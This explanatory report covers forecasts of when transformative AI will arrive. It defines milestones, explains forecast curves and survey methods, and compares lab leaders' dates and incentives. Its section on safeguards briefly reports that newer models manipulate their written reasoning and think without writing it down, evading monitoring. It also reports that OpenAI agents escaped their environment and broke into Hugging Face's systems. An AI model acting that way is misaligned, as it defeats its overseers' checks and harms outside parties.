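# When transformative AI will arrive: the forecasts, why some lab leaders expect it before 2030, and what this means for safety planning

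## What a timeline forecasts and how to read one

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability. One forecaster may mean AI that can do all of a company's programming, another AI that beats people at every kind of work. The more careful timelines give probabilities spread over years. Until a few years ago the subject interested few people outside AI research, but now ministers, investors and the heads of AI companies face decisions that depend on it. Before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, people with "short timelines" expected advanced AI in ten to twenty years, according to the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) in *Broad Timelines*. People with long timelines now expect it in ten to twenty years.

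### How developers train the systems and run them

The forecasts mostly concern language models such as ChatGPT and Claude. Each is built around a neural network, which is a vast array of adjustable numbers called weights. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer runs a huge amount of text through the network and adjusts the weights so that it gets better at predicting the next fragment of text. The resulting model contains a lot of knowledge but is not yet much use for completing tasks. In reinforcement learning, which comes next, the model attempts tasks repeatedly, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make successful behaviour more likely. This is easiest when a computer can check the result, such as whether code passes its tests, and harder for work that is difficult to score, such as running a business.

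A trained model also does better when it uses more computing power to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Researchers call this computing power test-time compute. Developers can then wrap the model in ordinary software, called a scaffold, which gives it tools such as a web browser, feeds back the result of each step and prompts it for the next. A model running in such a loop is called an agent. It can work for hours, start other agents and divide the job among them. The writer Benjamin Todd argued in March 2025 that pretraining, reinforcement learning, test-time compute and scaffolding would all keep driving progress through 2028. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that all four have done so thus far. Since better algorithms get more out of the same chips, forecasters often combine hardware and algorithms into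 one quantity, effective compute, which is the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in the algorithms.

AI companies use these agents to develop AI. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports that research staff at the leading companies now delegate core tasks to teams of agents, and that some delegate all their coding. Each generation of AI therefore helps build the next, so forecasters watch most closely for milestones inside the AI companies.

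### The milestones

The most detailed set of milestones comes from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group of the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines the first, the Automated Coder, as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A company could reach this point and still keep its engineers, because engineers and AI may do better together than either would alone.

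Coding is only part of research. Somebody also has to choose which experiments to run and work out what the results mean, a skill the group calls research taste. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines a Superhuman AI Researcher as an AI so capable that a company with it would rather dismiss all its human researchers than employ the best human team in the world without AI. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines it as an AI that makes all human researchers obsolete. The next level is top-expert-dominating AI, or TED-AI, which is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is the level above that, which the group places twice as far above the best humans as the best humans are above the median professional.

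Forecasters call the period from the automation of AI research to superintelligence the takeoff, and they disagree about its length. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, expects it to be short because an AI that can take over AI research can build better AI with little or no human work, a process called recursive self-improvement. Tadepalli (2026) points out in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that people with long timelines usually dispute this link between automated AI research and a short takeoff. They think the step to TED-AI depends on things outside the AI company, such as collecting data in fields other than AI research. If they are right, evidence that AI is speeding up AI research can bring forward the forecast date of the Superhuman AI Researcher without changing the forecast date of TED-AI.

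Artificial general intelligence (AGI), the most famous milestone, has no fixed place on this ladder. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the American research organisation RAND, uses the term mainly for systems that do most economically valuable work at or above human level, but it also lists seven other definitions. One of them compares AI with a well-educated adult in ten areas of cognition, and GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model of 2025, scored 57 percent on that measure. Yet Ord notes that a February 2026 piece in *Nature* argued that the best current models already count as AGI. He compares the concept to a cloud on a mountainside, which is easy to see from the valley but has no exact point where a hiker enters it. The AI Futures Project has largely replaced the term with its own milestones.

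Surveys of researchers use a different term, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) defined HLMI for its respondents as the point when unaided machines can accomplish every task "better and more cheaply than human workers". Read literally, that includes physical work such as wiring a house, so HLMI requires robots as well as software and should come later than TED-AI. In their list of definitions, however, Sarma and colleagues use the same term for an older and much lower bar, doing most human professions at least as well as a typical human.

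Grace and colleagues also asked about the full automation of labour, when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the two events should fall close together, but the survey's median dates were 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation. Sarma and colleagues attribute the later date to full automation requiring economic deployment as well as capability, but both definitions exclude deployment with the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption". Grace and colleagues acknowledge that some respondents may have ignored this instruction. They also note that only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption, and that only the full automation question came after a series of questions about particular jobs. They do not know which of these, if any, produced the gap.

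Transformative AI differs from all of these because it is defined by its effects. Sarma and colleagues trace the term to Holden Karnofsky, who used it in 2016 for AI that brings a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. It should therefore arrive after whatever capability produces the change. Ord defines it as AI that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if it were misaligned, that is, if it pursued aims its developers did not intend. He admits that this is vague but finds that precise definitions have problems too. With a milestone such as "AI can replace 99% of current fully remote jobs", the forecaster has to guess how hard the final one percent will be, and people may keep some of those jobs purely for reasons of legal responsibility.

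### Capability, deployment and transformation

Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages that a single date tends to blur together. A capability exists once the first system that has it runs somewhere, probably inside the company that developed it. Deployment comes when people build the capability into widely used products and ways of working. Transformation begins when the effects on productivity, labour markets, national security or geopolitics become measurable on a large scale. A computer scientist who forecasts AGI by 2030 and an economist who forecasts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right.

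The lag can be very long. When American manufacturers adopted electricity, productivity across the sector did not rise until two to four decades after the first adoption. Sarma and colleagues doubt that AI will repeat this, because software spreads almost instantly (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months) and because capable AI might help with its own deployment. The ChatGPT figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because it measures adoption, and the long wait in the factories came after adoption had begun.

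Large consequences can come before the later stages. A company with a Superhuman AI Researcher could use it to develop its successor without releasing anything to the public. Sarma and colleagues therefore want capability to guide safety and security measures, while labour and education policy can follow observed economic effects. Mowshowitz adds that when some people talk about timelines, they mean the time until the point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change how things turn out. That point could pass before AI had any noticeable economic effect.

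### Reading a forecast as a curve

People usually summarize a forecaster's curve with three dates, by which the forecaster gives the event a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened. The 50% date is the median, and the 90% date leaves a 10% chance that the event happens later or never. In December 2025 Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gave mid-2027, mid-2032 and 2085 for the Automated Coder. He has since moved his dates considerably earlier, but the shape of that forecast is typical, with the median five years after the first date and more than fifty years before the last.

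Timelines lean this way partly because a future milestone cannot arrive before today but could arrive at any later date. Another reason is that growth in computing power and other inputs may soon slow, as companies reach limits on chip production, investment and energy. The AI Futures Project sees a significant chance of this. If it happens before a milestone arrives, each further year will bring less progress than the years before it, and the remaining probability will be spread thinly over a long period.

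The figures in this table are invented. They stand for one forecaster's view, at the end of 2026, of when some milestone will arrive.

| Period | Chance that it arrives in this period | Chance that it has arrived by the end |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 10% |
| 2028 | 15% | 25% |
| 2029 | 11% | 36% |
| 2030 | 9% | 45% |
| 2031 | 8% | 53% |
| 2032 | 6% | 59% |
| 2033 | 5% | 64% |
| 2034 | 4% | 68% |
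| 2035 | 4% | 72% |
| 2036–2040 | 10% | 82% |
| 2041–2050 | 8% | 90% |
| After 2050, or never | 10% | – |

The most likely single year, or mode, is 2028. The median, the date when the right-hand column passes 50%, falls in 2031. The two differ because the mode depends only on the largest entry, while the median depends on the whole table, including the 28% beyond 2035. Spreading that 28% thinly over later years would change neither figure. Moving 3 points of it to 2029 and 5 points to 2030 would bring the median forward to 2030 but leave the mode at 2028. The 10% date is the end of 2027, and the 90% date is the end of 2050. The table has no average date because part of the last row stands for "never".

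Anyone who hears only "2028" from this forecaster will probably expect the event that year, but there is a 75% chance that it will not have happened by the end of 2028. If it hasn't, the forecaster removes the first two rows and scales up the rest to total 100%. The median is now 2033, two years later than before, though the forecaster has learned only that the event has not happened yet.

Newspapers made a related mistake about *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario that describes the arrival of superhuman AI. When the group published it, they considered 2027 the most likely year, but their medians were later, at 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland. In early 2026 several newspapers compared the group's newer, later figures with the old most likely year and reported a long postponement. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed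 since AI 2027* compares medians with medians, and shows that Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030.

A wide curve also changes which plans are sensible. Ord took one of Kokotajlo's forecasts for TED-AI, with a median of 2030, and split it by American presidential terms. This gave a 28% chance of arrival in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later still. The next term is the most likely, but a government that planned only for that term would have a 65% chance of being wrong. Ord suspects that much of the disagreement over timelines comes from people describing different parts of similar curves. In the invented table, for example, "it could well come within three years" and "it will more likely take longer than that" are both true.

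Grace and colleagues took three pairs of year and probability from each respondent, fitted a smooth curve to each set, and averaged the curves. The 50% date of the averaged curve is not the date by which half the researchers expect HLMI, because a minority with very early or very late dates can shift it.

### Forecasts with a condition attached

A forecast can be about what will happen or about what would happen if nobody slowed AI down. The AI Futures Project was unclear for some time about which kind it was making. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead clarified in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible. When Lifland and colleagues forecast in November that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, they added "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown", although they called for such a slowdown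 in the same post.

A forecast that assumes nobody intervenes can give a much higher probability than one that doesn't. Suppose a milestone has a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2028 if nobody intervenes, and there is a 30% chance that governments or companies slow development enough to rule this out. The overall chance of arrival by that date is then 70% of 50%, or 35%. Two forecasters may agree about everything even though one publishes 50% and the other 35%. If such a slowdown does happen, however, nobody can check whether the 50% forecast was any good.

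Public statements from AI companies often leave out more than the condition. Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, but nobody can judge that prediction without a definition of the phrase. The probability is also unclear. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* examines the company's wording. Some of it, such as "we expect", suggests better than even odds, while other statements sound weaker.

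## The dates lab leaders give and why some expect AI before 2030

Anthropic took the phrase "powerful AI" from its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who introduced it in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) and repeated the definition in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026. He means a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, mathematics, engineering and writing. It can do anything on a computer that a person working remotely can do, and it can work alone on tasks that take days or weeks. Its developer could run millions of copies, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. This is close to TED-AI on the AI Futures Project's ladder, so a forecast of powerful AI is a much stronger claim than a forecast of AI that does most jobs about as well as people.

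### What the leaders have predicted

In March 2025, Anthropic formally told the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. That September, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote that developers were on track to be able to build such a system by the end of 2026 and run many copies of it in 2027.

Amodei's own dates have been looser than the company's formal date, and all of them later. At Davos in January 2025 he predicted that AI would outdo nearly everyone at nearly everything in two or three years, as Kanchwala recalls in *'It's Soon'*. A year later he wrote that powerful AI could be one to two years away but might also be considerably further off. He saw "a decent chance" of the early date and "a very strong chance" that it would come in the next few years. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from June, Amodei (2026)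 considers powerful AI likely if existing trends continue for another year or two. Counted from when he made them, the first two predictions point to 2027 and the third to between mid-2027 and mid-2028, so his dates have slipped by about half a year in a year and a half.

Anthropic's latest formal statement is about the speed of AI research and gives no year for powerful AI. On 2 November 2026 the company amended the prospectus for its share offering. *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Anthropic now warns it may soon reach the threshold for AI-driven acceleration in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments. Anthropic bases this on internal estimates and on what it expects of its next models. It has concluded that no existing model crosses the threshold, though it is still evaluating the data. In June, Clark and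 his colleague Marina Favaro had similarly written that AI development was heading towards recursive self-improvement, according to Fortune (2026).

Demis Hassabis, who co-founded the lab that became Google DeepMind, has moved his date the most. For a long time he said that AGI was at least five to ten years away (程, *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, 2026). In May 2026 he still expected it around 2030, though he now considered 2029 possible, according to Axios' *DeepMind CEO*. In June he said three to five years, give or take a year, and in October he told the *Wall Street Journal* two to three years, according to the Chinese news outlet 澎湃新闻 in *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). In those four months, the midpoint of his range moved forward by a little over a year, from mid-2030 to spring 2029.

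Hassabis also sets an unusually high bar for AGI. He defines it as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and he has proposed an "Einstein Test" for it. A model trained only on knowledge available up to 1911 would have to derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. 程 describes a version that stops at 1901 and asks for Einstein's papers of 1905. Very few people have had the ability these tests require, but Hassabis wants AGI to cover the best of human thought as well as the average.

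His co-founder Shane Legg uses a lower bar for AGI. In December 2025 Legg gave a 50% chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028, meaning an agent that can do the mental tasks people can typically do. He had given the same odds for AGI by 2028 in an interview two years earlier. He has kept to one forecast longer than any other leader, and in 2011 he had already described on his blog a probability curve for AGI's arrival with its mean at 2028 and its peak at 2025.

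OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in September 2024 that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away, which would mean 2030 at the earliest. A year later he told the German newspaper *Die Welt* that he would be very surprised if there were no models by 2030 that "do things that we ourselves cannot do". He added that within a couple of years AI could plausibly make scientific discoveries beyond unaided humans, which he might call superintelligence. *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) is a reprint that appeared nine months after the 2030 remark and presents it as Altman's boldest prediction yet.

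Altman set more precise goals for OpenAI in October 2025: an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and a full automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced on 6 September that the company had reached the first goal and kept the date for the second. OpenAI defines an intern as a system that does clearly specified research tasks for the people directing it, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. The automated researcher would advance deep learning and alignment "under human supervision". This wording doesn't require it to make human researchers unnecessary, so OpenAI could meet its goal before anyone had built a Superhuman AI Researcher.

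In the same week, just after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, some of the company's leaders spoke as though AGI had arrived. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that OpenAI executives and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, openly invoked AGI. A month later, Hassabis gave his date of 2028 or 2029. Both sides could be right, because OpenAI's definition requires only that AI can do most economically valuable work, a far lower bar than the Einstein Test.

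Elon Musk, whose company xAI develops the Grok models, gives the earliest dates for AI smarter than any single human. In March 2024 he expected it in 2025, and AI smarter than all humans combined by 2029. At Davos in January 2026 he moved both dates back by a year or two, putting the first at the end of 2026 or in 2027 and the second in 2030 or 2031.

| Who, and when | Milestone | Date given |
|---|---|---|
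| Musk, January 2026 | AI smarter than any one human | End of 2026, or 2027 |
| Amodei, June 2026 | Powerful AI | Likely by mid-2027 to mid-2028 if scaling continues |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Automated AI researcher under human supervision | March 2028 (a goal) |
| Legg, December 2025 | Minimal AGI | 50% by 2028 |
| Hassabis, October 2026 | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | Late 2028 to late 2029 |
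| Altman, September 2025 | Models that do things people cannot | By 2030 |

Legg is the only one of the six who gives a probability with his date, so the other five dates could reflect quite different degrees of confidence. The order of the rows is also a poor guide to who is most optimistic. Hassabis is near the bottom partly because his date is for a more capable system.

### Three meanings of "too late"

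Someone who calls 2030 too late may just mean that AGI will probably arrive before then. Musk believes this, as do Hassabis (since October) and Amodei, by their own definitions. Legg gives an even chance by 2028, which implies somewhat better than even odds by 2030. Altman's 2025 remark doesn't quite commit him to this view, because a person can be sure that something will happen by 2030 without expecting it much earlier.

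Another milestone is AI taking over most AI research. If this happens in 2028, events may speed up from then even if AGI does not arrive until 2031. Anthropic and OpenAI now put this milestone at the centre of their public statements. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that AI might be one to two years from building its next generation autonomously. In *An Alien Mind*, Jakub Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, strongly expects that the present speed of progress "could be sustained into recursive self-improvement". His view does not depend on AGI, because he thinks AI only has to surpass enough human abilities, rather than match them all, to become very useful or very dangerous. Hassabis is more reserved. In May he described what he saw as "soft self-improvement", meaning that coding agents were making engineers much more productive but the systems were not yet getting better on their own.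 He said all the leading companies were focused on going further.

The remaining meaning is about safeguards. A law or technical method planned for 2030 could come too late for systems that companies build in 2028, whatever anyone calls those systems. Pachocki argues this in most detail. He reports that OpenAI can rely less and less on its main way of checking its models, which is to read the reasoning they write out before they answer. The newest models are better at thinking without writing anything down, and they are getting better at manipulating their written reasoning. He believes no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed "for much longer". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and is not clearly on track to have one.

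Amodei writes that Congress can take several years to act, and that in that time AI can go from "an amusing toy" to powerful AI. He considers the policies now under way at least a year behind the technology. Hassabis gives a similar date and agrees that society has only a few years to prepare. Kanchwala cites a report that Hassabis warned in October of a serious security incident within about two years unless standards rise. But Hassabis draws a different conclusion from Amodei's. He told the *Wall Street Journal* in the same month that wrong regulation is worse than none, and that governments would almost inevitably get it wrong if they legislated before they understood the technology.

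The argument about safeguards depends least on the forecasts. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their intended environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI paused some of its training in response. One can conclude that the safeguards around those agents were inadequate without expecting AGI by 2029. The argument about AI research depends more on the forecasts, because it also relies on the disputed claim that automating research would lead to a short takeoff.

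### The reasons leaders give

Amodei's main reason is that AI gets predictably better as developers add computing power and training tasks. He and his co-founders were among the first to document this trend, known as the scaling laws. He writes that in about three years, AI went from struggling with elementary school arithmetic to making progress on unsolved mathematical problems. If the trend continues, which he calls uncertain, he thinks it "cannot possibly be more than a few years" before AI is better than people at essentially everything.

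Amodei extrapolates from a trend in every cognitive skill "we are able to measure" to a conclusion about essentially everything. Pachocki, who also bases his expectations on scaling, says that present methods generally improve easily measured abilities faster than hard-to-measure ones. If Pachocki is right, Amodei's trend could continue as he expects and AI could still lag behind people in work that nobody knows how to score. Powerful AI would then arrive later than the trend suggests. Automated AI research would probably be delayed less, since much of that work is code and experiments that a computer can check, although deciding which experiments are worth running is harder to score.

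Leaders at Anthropic and OpenAI also say that AI is already speeding up their own research, and Amodei therefore thinks the trend line underestimates future progress. As evidence of the speedup, Clark and Favaro cite company records showing that Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic adds to its codebase. Pachocki, who used to type all his code by hand, has told an interviewer that AI now finishes over a weekend experiments that once took him a week to code. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments*, he still does not trust it with complex design. Such records and experiences are good evidence that AI does a lot of the work, but weaker evidence about the pace of discovery, because researchers may also be waiting for computing power or a good idea. OpenAI itself warns that research as a whole will probably speed up less than its figures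 on code and experiments suggest.

Some lab leaders also base their forecasts on results that outsiders have not yet seen. Pachocki bases his expectation of recursive self-improvement on "internal results", and Amodei mentions how the models coming in the next few months are shaping up. Neither publishes these results, so outsiders have to decide how far to trust their accounts.

Hassabis relies instead on his judgement as a researcher about method. He told Axios in May that his forecast reflected growing confidence that the industry had found the right technical path. He said he could see agents beginning to work and could imagine what they would be like in another year. 澎湃新闻 also links his October date to progress at Isomorphic Labs, the drug discovery company he runs. The company reports more than double the accuracy of the earlier system AlphaFold 3 on the hardest problems of how drugs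 bind to proteins. That result is impressive, but because the system is specialised, it supports his view that AI will be valuable in science more than it supports a date for AI with the full range of human abilities.

OpenAI's date of March 2028 is a goal, and the company can influence whether it meets it by assigning more people and chips to the project or settling for an easier version of the milestone. OpenAI says that it reached the intern goal "according to our measurements", and no outside body had to agree. In OpenAI's own data for the six months before the announcement, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. This does not contradict the claim, since interns can need help, but the word "intern" leaves unclear how much help is allowed. The same ambiguity would matter much more for an automated researcher.

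### Insiders who expect later dates

Ilya Sutskever, Pachocki's predecessor as chief scientist of OpenAI, did as much as anyone to establish that larger models work better. In November 2025 he gave a range of five to twenty years for a system that can learn as well as a human and would then become superhuman. That range runs from late 2030 to late 2045, beginning just after Hassabis's ends. He thinks companies can no longer rely on scaling and that progress again depends on new ideas. He argued that models do very well on tests but generalise far worse than people do. His milestone also differs in that it concerns how a system learns more than what it can already do. A model could automate a lot of AI research without learning as well as a person does, so Sutskever could be right about his milestone even if OpenAI met its goal.

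Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, disagrees more fundamentally. In February 2025, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist, he said that developers would not reach human-level AI "by just scaling up" language models, as Barfield (2025) reports in *Startups and academics clash*. LeCun thinks human-level AI will need models that learn how the physical world behaves, and he has since left Meta to start a company to work on them.

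LeCun rejected a method and gave no date. Since then, the companies have gone beyond pure scaling and now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, test-time compute and agents that use tools. Someone who agreed with him about pure scaling in early 2025 could still expect the combination to reach human-level AI. LeCun himself thinks the whole approach lacks an essential part, an understanding of the physical world. Mathematical proofs and working code do little to refute this, because they don't require that understanding. But they do show that AI can get very far in research without it, which matters for any milestone short of HLMI.

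Both statements predate the results of 2026, and a forecaster should allow for that when weighing them against Hassabis's date. In November 2025 Sutskever had not seen GPT-6 Astra or the mathematics that followed it. Hassabis brought his date forward after seeing another year of progress.

### Incentives, self-selection and inside information

The leaders who give early dates also sell the technology. In 2025 the German AI researcher Kristian Kersting said in Barfield's article that companies have "made these big investments, and they have to pay off". The investments have grown enormously since then. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the company's prospectus, reports that Anthropic alone has committed to spending about $800 billion on computing power. Mowshowitz concludes that recursive self-improvement is the core of the business plan, and that Anthropic tells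 investors it will lose to its rivals without it. A company in this position would want investors to believe in an early date even if its leaders had doubts.

Kersting thinks the warnings serve the same purpose. In his parody, the companies declare the technology so dangerous that only they can operate it, which leaves everyone else dependent on them. Some of what Amodei has said fits this poorly. Rogelberg (2025), in *'I'm deeply uncomfortable'*, reports that Amodei does not think AI leaders, himself included, should be in charge of the technology's future, and he has asked for binding regulation of his own industry. But public statements are weak evidence of what a company will do. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, says that technology companies have a long history of saying one thing while paying lobbyists to do the opposite, and he points to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state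 proposals to require outside audits.

The prospectus is a better test than interviews because American law makes a company liable for misleading statements in it. Anthropic warns investors there of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. But lawyers also add warnings to protect the company from later lawsuits, so a risk can appear in a prospectus even if no one at the company worries about it. Mowshowitz's finding is stronger evidence: the document mentions existential risk only briefly and plays the danger down, though it keeps the prospect of self-improving AI. If companies stressed the danger mainly to attract investors, Anthropic should have stressed it more when it was selling shares to the public. It therefore seems doubtful that companies exaggerate the danger to raise money, but they may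 still exaggerate the speed of progress.

Staff who leave a lab give up much of their financial interest in it, so they would have little reason to keep repeating a sales pitch. Jacob Coxon, who spent three years on pretraining research at OpenAI and then Anthropic, left in September 2026 and accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". He wrote that his resignation was "not a marketing stunt", according to The State of AI. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he was willing to lose his shares rather than sign an agreement not to criticise the company, and he went on to publish some of the best-known short timelines. People who give later dates have commercial interests too. Sutskever and LeCun both run companies whose investors are betting that the leading laboratories have missed something.

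Profit therefore explains some of the wording and the timing, but probably not the belief itself. Hassabis has admitted that he chose a provocative phrase in May, when he said humanity stood in the "foothills of the singularity", to get governments and economists to take the subject more seriously.

Self-selection is harder to answer. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University suggests that people who are very optimistic about present techniques are more likely to take a job at a company pursuing them, so their belief comes before their inside view. Legg is the clearest case, as he was predicting human-level AI for the 2020s before he helped found DeepMind in 2010. Departures like Coxon's do not answer this objection, because people who leave over the risks of superintelligence had usually taken the idea seriously when they joined. Ten executives who agree also count for much less than ten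 independent forecasters would, because they chose the same industry, look at the same trend lines and talk to one another.

The lab leaders may still be right. If a field attracts people who expect it to succeed, outsiders should give less weight to insiders' optimism, but they can still learn from insiders who change their minds. Hassabis was already running a leading laboratory when he said five to ten years, so his choice of career cannot explain why he now says two to three. He probably shortened his forecast because of something he saw in between, unless competition with OpenAI and Anthropic made the old one awkward.

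The usual reply to both objections is that insiders see models before the public does. In September 2026, for example, five days after releasing Astra, OpenAI revealed that a more powerful unreleased model had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous in mathematics. OpenAI's staff therefore had a more current view of AI that week than anyone judging by the products on sale.

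Insiders know what the next model can do and have some idea of the one after it, which gives them an advantage of perhaps several months, but Hassabis's and Sutskever's forecasts differ by years. Inside information should therefore carry more weight on near-term milestones, such as how much of the companies' own research AI will be doing in 2027, than on whether AI will have every human ability by 2029. Insiders have to extrapolate that far ahead like everyone else, and they disagree about the answer even though they all have access to unreleased models.

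Insiders can also underestimate progress. Anthropic, the company with the earliest formal date for powerful AI, told investors in its amended prospectus that it had previously been slow to notice that its own research had sped up considerably, and that it could be slow to notice again. Outsiders can take this as a reason to distrust insiders' judgement, but it is also evidence that insiders don't always exaggerate.

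## Surveys of researchers, forecasters and safety specialists

Surveys mostly reach people outside the leading AI companies, and most of those people give later dates than the companies' leaders do. Researchers and professional forecasters tend to expect AI to match people at all their work around the middle of the century, about twenty years later than Hassabis and Amodei expect it. AI safety specialists tend to expect it in the 2030s. These dates depend heavily on the wording of the question and the method used to combine the answers. For example, analysts have drawn central dates of 2047, 2073 and 2116 from a single survey.

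### The AI Impacts surveys

That survey comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, the group asked researchers who publish at top AI venues almost the same questions. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes the largest round, which produced the dates of 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The group emailed everyone it could find who had published at six leading venues the year before and offered them $50 each. It got answers from 2,778 people, 15% of those it reached.

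The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) barely moved between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, from 2061 to 2060, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI Impacts Survey*. In the 2023 survey, after the release of ChatGPT, it moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. Researchers also brought forward their forecasts for the full automation of labour, especially the later dates. In the 2016 survey, the median respondent gave it a 10% chance within 50 years, 50% within 100 years and 90% within 200, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). Respondents asked the same question in 2023 gave 40, 70 and 100 years.

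AI Impacts also asked researchers about takeoff, using the argument that once AI does nearly all research and development, a feedback loop would make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. In both 2016 and 2023, 29% of respondents considered this argument likely or quite likely to be right. The 2023 respondents also gave a median chance of only 10% that machines would become vastly better than humans at every profession within two years of HLMI, and 60% within thirty years. HLMI is a later starting point than the automation of AI research, so most of these researchers seem to doubt the short takeoff that several lab leaders expect.

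AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026. The full title of *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* ends with "sooner than we thought", so expectations have moved earlier again. Todd reports that the median respondent expected AI to first solve an open mathematical problem of Millennium Prize difficulty in about 2054. That estimate already looked out of date when it was published, because OpenAI announced a solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems the same month. Mathematics may be a special case, because a computer can check a proof, but the 21-month delay still makes the survey a poor guide to what researchers think now.

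### How wording and averaging change the date

In the 2023 survey, 1,714 people answered the HLMI question and 774 others answered the question about full automation. AI Impacts randomly assigned each person one of the two questions, so the groups should have held similar views, and nobody could notice a conflict between their own answers to both. AI Impacts also asked half of the respondents for the number of years until the event had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible, and the other half for the probability that it would be feasible within a set number of years. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reports the raw medians.

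| What respondents had to give | Median answer for HLMI | Median answer for full automation |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 years | 70 years |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years | 50% | – |
| Chance within 50 years | – | 10% |

Researchers asked to name a year put even odds on HLMI by 2043, while those asked for probabilities reached even odds only for 2063. The description of the event affected forecasts even more than whether researchers were asked for a year or a probability. For two events that should happen at nearly the same time, one group gave a 30% chance within twenty years and the other gave 2%.

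The first row of the table involves no curve fitting or averaging, and its two dates are fifty years apart, so most of the 69-year gap between 2047 and 2116 must come from how people understood the questions. The HLMI question's assumption of undisrupted science can hardly be the whole explanation, since a respondent would have to expect a disruption that delayed progress by half a century. The questions about particular jobs, which came before the full automation question, seem a more likely cause. Someone who has just estimated when AI could replace a surgeon may then picture the occupation that is hardest to automate, while "every task" may bring to mind a single very capable machine. Whatever the cause, people with a settled view of when AI will do all human work would not have given such different answers. Press reports mention the HLMI date far more often than the later one, which tends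 to hide the problem.

To combine the answers, Grace and colleagues average everyone's probability for each year. Suppose that five researchers give an event chances of 80%, 10%, 5%, 5% and 0% by 2040. The average is 20%, although four of the five said 10% or less, and the median is 5%. If the same five give chances of 100%, 100%, 95%, 90% and 5% by 2100, the one sceptic lowers the average to 78%, while the median is 95%. Averaging therefore produces a flatter curve than taking the median, reaching 20% earlier and 80% later. The averaged curve for full automation doesn't reach 80% until 2843.

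Adamczewski pooled the answers to both questions and took the median for each year. This gave a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He is moderately confident that pooling is an improvement, but has very little confidence that the median is better than the average, so 2047 and 2073 are both defensible summaries. He also criticises the curve that earlier analysts fitted to each person's three answers, because it can match only two of them exactly. In one case it turned a 90% chance within 150 years into 99.98%, though replacing the curve hardly changed the overall result.

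He would rather people stopped quoting a single year, partly because it hides how much the researchers disagree. A quarter of them gave full automation less than a 1% chance by 2048, and another quarter gave it more than 60%.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

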